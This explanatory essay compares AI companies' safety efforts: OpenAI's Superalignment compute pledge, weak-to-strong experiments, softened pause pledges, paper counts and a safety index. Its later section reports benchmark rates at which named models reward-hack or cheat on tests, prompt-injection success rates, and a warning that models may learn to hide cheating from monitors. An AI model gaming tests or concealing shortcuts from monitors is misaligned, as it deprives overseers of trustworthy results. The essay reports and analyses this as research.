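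### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. The team's plan included training misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods could detect what was wrong with them.

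In 2023, companies shaped a chatbot's behaviour largely by having people judge its answers. That stops working when a model writes programs or proofs that its judges can't follow. No such model existed yet, so the team's main experiment used a weak model in place of the human judges and a stronger one in place of a superintelligence.

Collin Burns and colleagues published the results that December as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, on tasks with known answers. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that GPT-4 recovered:

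(GPT-4 taught by the weak model − weak model) ÷ (GPT-4 taught with correct answers − weak model).

For example, the weak model might score 60 per cent, and GPT-4 might score 90 when trained on correct answers. If GPT-4 scores 75 when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half the gap. It would recover none of the gap if it only reproduced the weak model's mistakes.

On language tasks, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the performance gap between the smallest teacher model and GPT-4. The researchers then changed the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's labels, and it recovered nearly 80 per cent. This was encouraging because it suggested that a strong model may already have learned much of what a weak teacher's labels are meant to teach it. But GPT-4 usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting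 which answers people prefer, the task closest to real chatbot training. Human mistakes may also be easier for a powerful model to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research efforts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

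Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. Quartz's summary of that report adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's actual share was about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have left OpenAI unhappy. But the two investigations, published almost two years apart, both found that the team got far less than a fifth. Leike had also said publicly that his team sometimes struggled to get computing power.

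### What the promise was worth

OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promise would not have grown with the company. If total computing power triples every year and the reserved amount stays fixed, its share of the total after t years is

0.2 ÷ 3^t.

| Years after the promise | Total computing power | Reserved for safety | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
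| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is roughly three times that for 2025. If the budget had tripled every year until it reached $50 billion, the reserved part would now be worth about $370 million a year. A research team could do a great deal with that, but "20 per cent" is very misleading, because the reserved part would now be less than 1 per cent of the company's computing budget.

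On a less generous reading, OpenAI's statement that it was dedicating this computing power "over the next four years" could also mean a fixed quantity to be used up gradually. Spread evenly, that would be 5 per cent of the total at the start and less than 0.2 per cent after three years.

When the team ended, ten months after the announcement, it would have been entitled to about 8 per cent of OpenAI's computing power on the first reading and about 2 per cent on the second. If it was getting 1 to 2 per cent by then, OpenAI was giving it between an eighth and a quarter of what most people would have understood the promise to mean. On the second reading, the company was only slightly behind, and it might have planned to provide more in later years, but it dissolved the team before then. OpenAI said in the announcement that many other teams would contribute to the problem, so it could perhaps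 count some of their computing power too, but it has published no figures for this.

A promise like this would be much easier to check if the company stated it as a share of each year's total, defined which work counted, and let an outsider see the accounts.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI lost many more safety researchers in the months after Superalignment ended. Burns had left by August 2024, along with several colleagues and John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over alignment work from Leike. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. It disbanded a small Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

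Safety research continued at OpenAI after these closures. The company had other safety staff throughout, and since July 2026 they have worked inside the research organisation under Mia Glaese. But Sam Altman, in remarks to the New Yorker relayed by Tech Brew, distanced himself from much of the traditional thinking about AI safety and promised only "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A "safety-adjacent" project could be anything from a study of deception to a better spam filter, so it would be hard to hold him to that promise.

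### Money for outside researchers

Promises of money to outsiders are easier to check than promises of computing power to a company's own staff, because people outside the company know whether the money arrived. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, lists several such promises in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It reports that in February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic pays and mentors research fellows for four months at a time, and staff at all three companies mentor young researchers through a programme called MATS. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable grants or mentoring at Meta or xAI.

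These sums matter to small research groups but are tiny for the companies. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, so $7.5 million would have covered about three and a half hours of that spending. Anthropic and OpenAI also give outside safety researchers credits for using their models, typically up to $1,000, which is less than half of what the median researcher at OpenAI uses in a day.

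The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has made a much larger commitment of $25 billion. This covers curing diseases as well as technical work on "AI resilience", so the amount that goes to safety research could be large or quite small.

### Pledges to stop

Four companies promised to halt work or withhold a model if the model's abilities outpaced their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute documents that all four had softened the wording by June 2026.

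| Company | Earlier pledge | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models with a risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards; may adjust requirements if a competitor releases a risky model |
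| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, later softened to "may" | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" level; no release at "High" | Develop or release with mitigations |

Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is serious, and a company that holds this view is right to say so openly. But competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. The companies made these promises while their models were well short of the thresholds and withdrew them as the models got closer, which suggests that the promises would never have constrained any company whose models reached the thresholds.

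Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training, apparently without a firm pledge that required it, which complicates this conclusion a little. But nobody outside a company can predict when it will do this.

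### Counting safety papers

Published papers are the easiest output to compare. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a preprint server for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them by topic.

Thirty-one papers were about better ways of using human feedback, and 19 were about understanding what happens inside a model. Only one was about deliberately building misaligned models to study them, although that had been part of OpenAI's plan for Superalignment. None was about keeping control of a model that might be working against its developers.

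Delaney and colleagues think commercial incentives explain some of this pattern. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but companies would want it anyway because it also makes chatbots more helpful. A model deliberately trained to deceive has no obvious use in a product. Like long-term research generally, safety research seems to do best when it also improves the main model.

The Future of Life Institute has a newer count, which runs to the end of May 2026. It extends a collection that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies, compiled up to July 2025. The collection includes technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, but not papers on hallucinations (a model's confident factual errors) or the long reports that companies publish with each new model.

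| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no qualifying papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or the French company Mistral. It didn't assess Microsoft or Amazon.

The three leading companies published 34 such papers in 2024 and 38 in 2025, an increase of 12 per cent. OpenAI's research and development spending grew about two and a half times between those years, while its safety papers fell from 12 to 9. This is some evidence that safety research isn't keeping pace with the companies' other work, but it isn't strong, because they may be doing more safety research and publishing less of it. They may withhold some results because publishing them would help competitors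 build better models or help attackers get around a company's defences.

Such counts also depend heavily on how safety research is defined and how carefully the papers are counted. Delaney and colleagues missed relevant papers in the first version of their study because of an error in their code, which they later corrected. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition that includes bias, privacy and reliability, and relied on an OpenAI model to classify the papers. It found 383 safety and reliability papers with an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025. Adjusted for how many of the authors worked at each institution, these made up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12 per cent at six leading American universities.

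By the same adjusted method, Google DeepMind published 969 papers on generative AI of all kinds and Anthropic published 62. The institute counted similar numbers of safety papers for the two companies, so safety must make up a far larger share of what Anthropic publishes. This doesn't show that safety gets a far larger share of Anthropic's effort, because a company that publishes its safety work and keeps its training methods secret will look devoted to safety in any count of papers.

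Strauss and colleagues also object to the kind of safety work companies do. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, where people are already using these models. After the same adjustment, six papers concerned how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment. The companies have the best data on these problems, from their own users, but publishing it could expose them to lawsuits.

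### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than research. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores.

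Anthropic came first in July 2026 with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. No company got higher than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

The panel gives the index more depth than a count of papers, but the experts could grade only the evidence available to them. The institute admits that companies control most of the evidence and that it can't verify their claims. Two of the indicators also partly measure a company's relations with the institute: whether the company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

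This makes small changes hard to interpret. Meta rose from 1.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), partly because it had published a fuller safety framework, even though that framework replaced its promise to stop with a promise to mitigate. xAI fell from 1.17 and, for the first time, did not return the survey. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the unreturned survey probably doesn't fully explain its low score.

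### Testing how models behave

A third approach is to test the models instead of relying on what companies write. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios, at 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

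Google did much better on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Gray Swan tried up to 15 attacks, and they compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time, the best result of any model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result despite this partnership makes Gray Swan's claim to control its own findings more believable.

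Other tests of cheating give different rankings. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released CheatBench in autumn 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 per cent, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second, at 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gemini and Grok were again near the bottom, at 75 and 78 per cent. Because Meta's model came second, any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least as often. Earlier that year, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). GPT-5.4 did so about 14 per cent of the time.

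OpenAI may have greatly reduced cheating between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or Gray Swan's scenarios may give models less incentive to cheat. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, also warns that training can teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. A low rate may therefore partly reflect a model's improved ability to avoid detection. Even an accurate rate wouldn't measure how much research a company had done, since a simple change to the training tasks might remove most of the cheating.

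### Does structure explain the differences?

The table below lists these measures and where safety researchers work within each company. Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, shows how much results can vary within one lab.

| Company | Safety researchers | Papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Index score | Cheating rate (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate teams in the lab | 46 | 2.66 | 4.1% |
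| Google DeepMind | Separate teams in the lab | 40 | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| OpenAI | Inside the research organisation; one separate team until May 2024 | 28 | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Meta | Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs | 9 | 1.32 | Unknown |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful team | 0 | 0.65 | 50.9% |

The two companies with separate safety teams published the most papers, but this could be chance. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so even if structure made no difference, these two would come out on top one time in ten. Across three measures, the chance of finding such a pattern in at least one is about 27 per cent, assuming the measures are independent. The pattern doesn't hold for the other two measures, since OpenAI, which is not one of the two companies, is second on the index and has the least cheating.

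Google's results are more informative because one lab, with largely the same managers, made both Gemini models. Their cheating rates differ by about 55 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok. Where safety researchers sit in the organisation can't directly explain that difference. Perhaps Google took more care with the newer model, or the training that makes a Flash model fast and cheap also encourages shortcuts. Structure could still matter indirectly, by affecting which models the safety team focuses on, but no public evidence shows that it did.

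OpenAI published two safety papers in 2023, twelve in 2024, nine in 2025 and five in the first five months of 2026. Output didn't collapse after its separate team broke up in May 2024, which suggests that such a team isn't essential. But some of the 2024 papers were probably finished or nearly finished by then. We also can't tell from the count whether OpenAI dropped the team's harder, slower questions, because four years of work on controlling superintelligence might have produced few papers until the end.

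Neither money nor the age of the lab explains the differences well. Meta is far richer than Anthropic and founded FAIR eight years before Anthropic started in 2021, but it published a fifth as many papers. xAI had idle chips and published none.

Leadership fits the paper counts better. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three leading companies. Those three account for 114 of the 127 papers in the institute's count, or 90 per cent. Founders with this concern hire people who share it, and those people attract others, as when Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic. But Elon Musk warned about dangerous AI for years before he started xAI, so a founder's concern isn't enough.

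The cheating rates may depend more on a company's customers than on its founders. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from programming agents, and businesses won't keep paying for an agent that fakes test results. Google's assistants read people's email and web pages, so Google has a strong reason to make them resist prompt injection. These are guesses, but they would explain why Google did best on one test and worst on another, which its structure and leadership don't easily account for.

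The effects of leadership and structure are also hard to separate, because executives who value safety research tend to create teams for it, and executives who lose interest close them. The best evidence would come from a company that moved its safety researchers while keeping the same leaders. OpenAI came fairly close to this in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Glaese, but its head of safety left at the same time. The institute's paper count ends two months before that move, so it can't show the effect.
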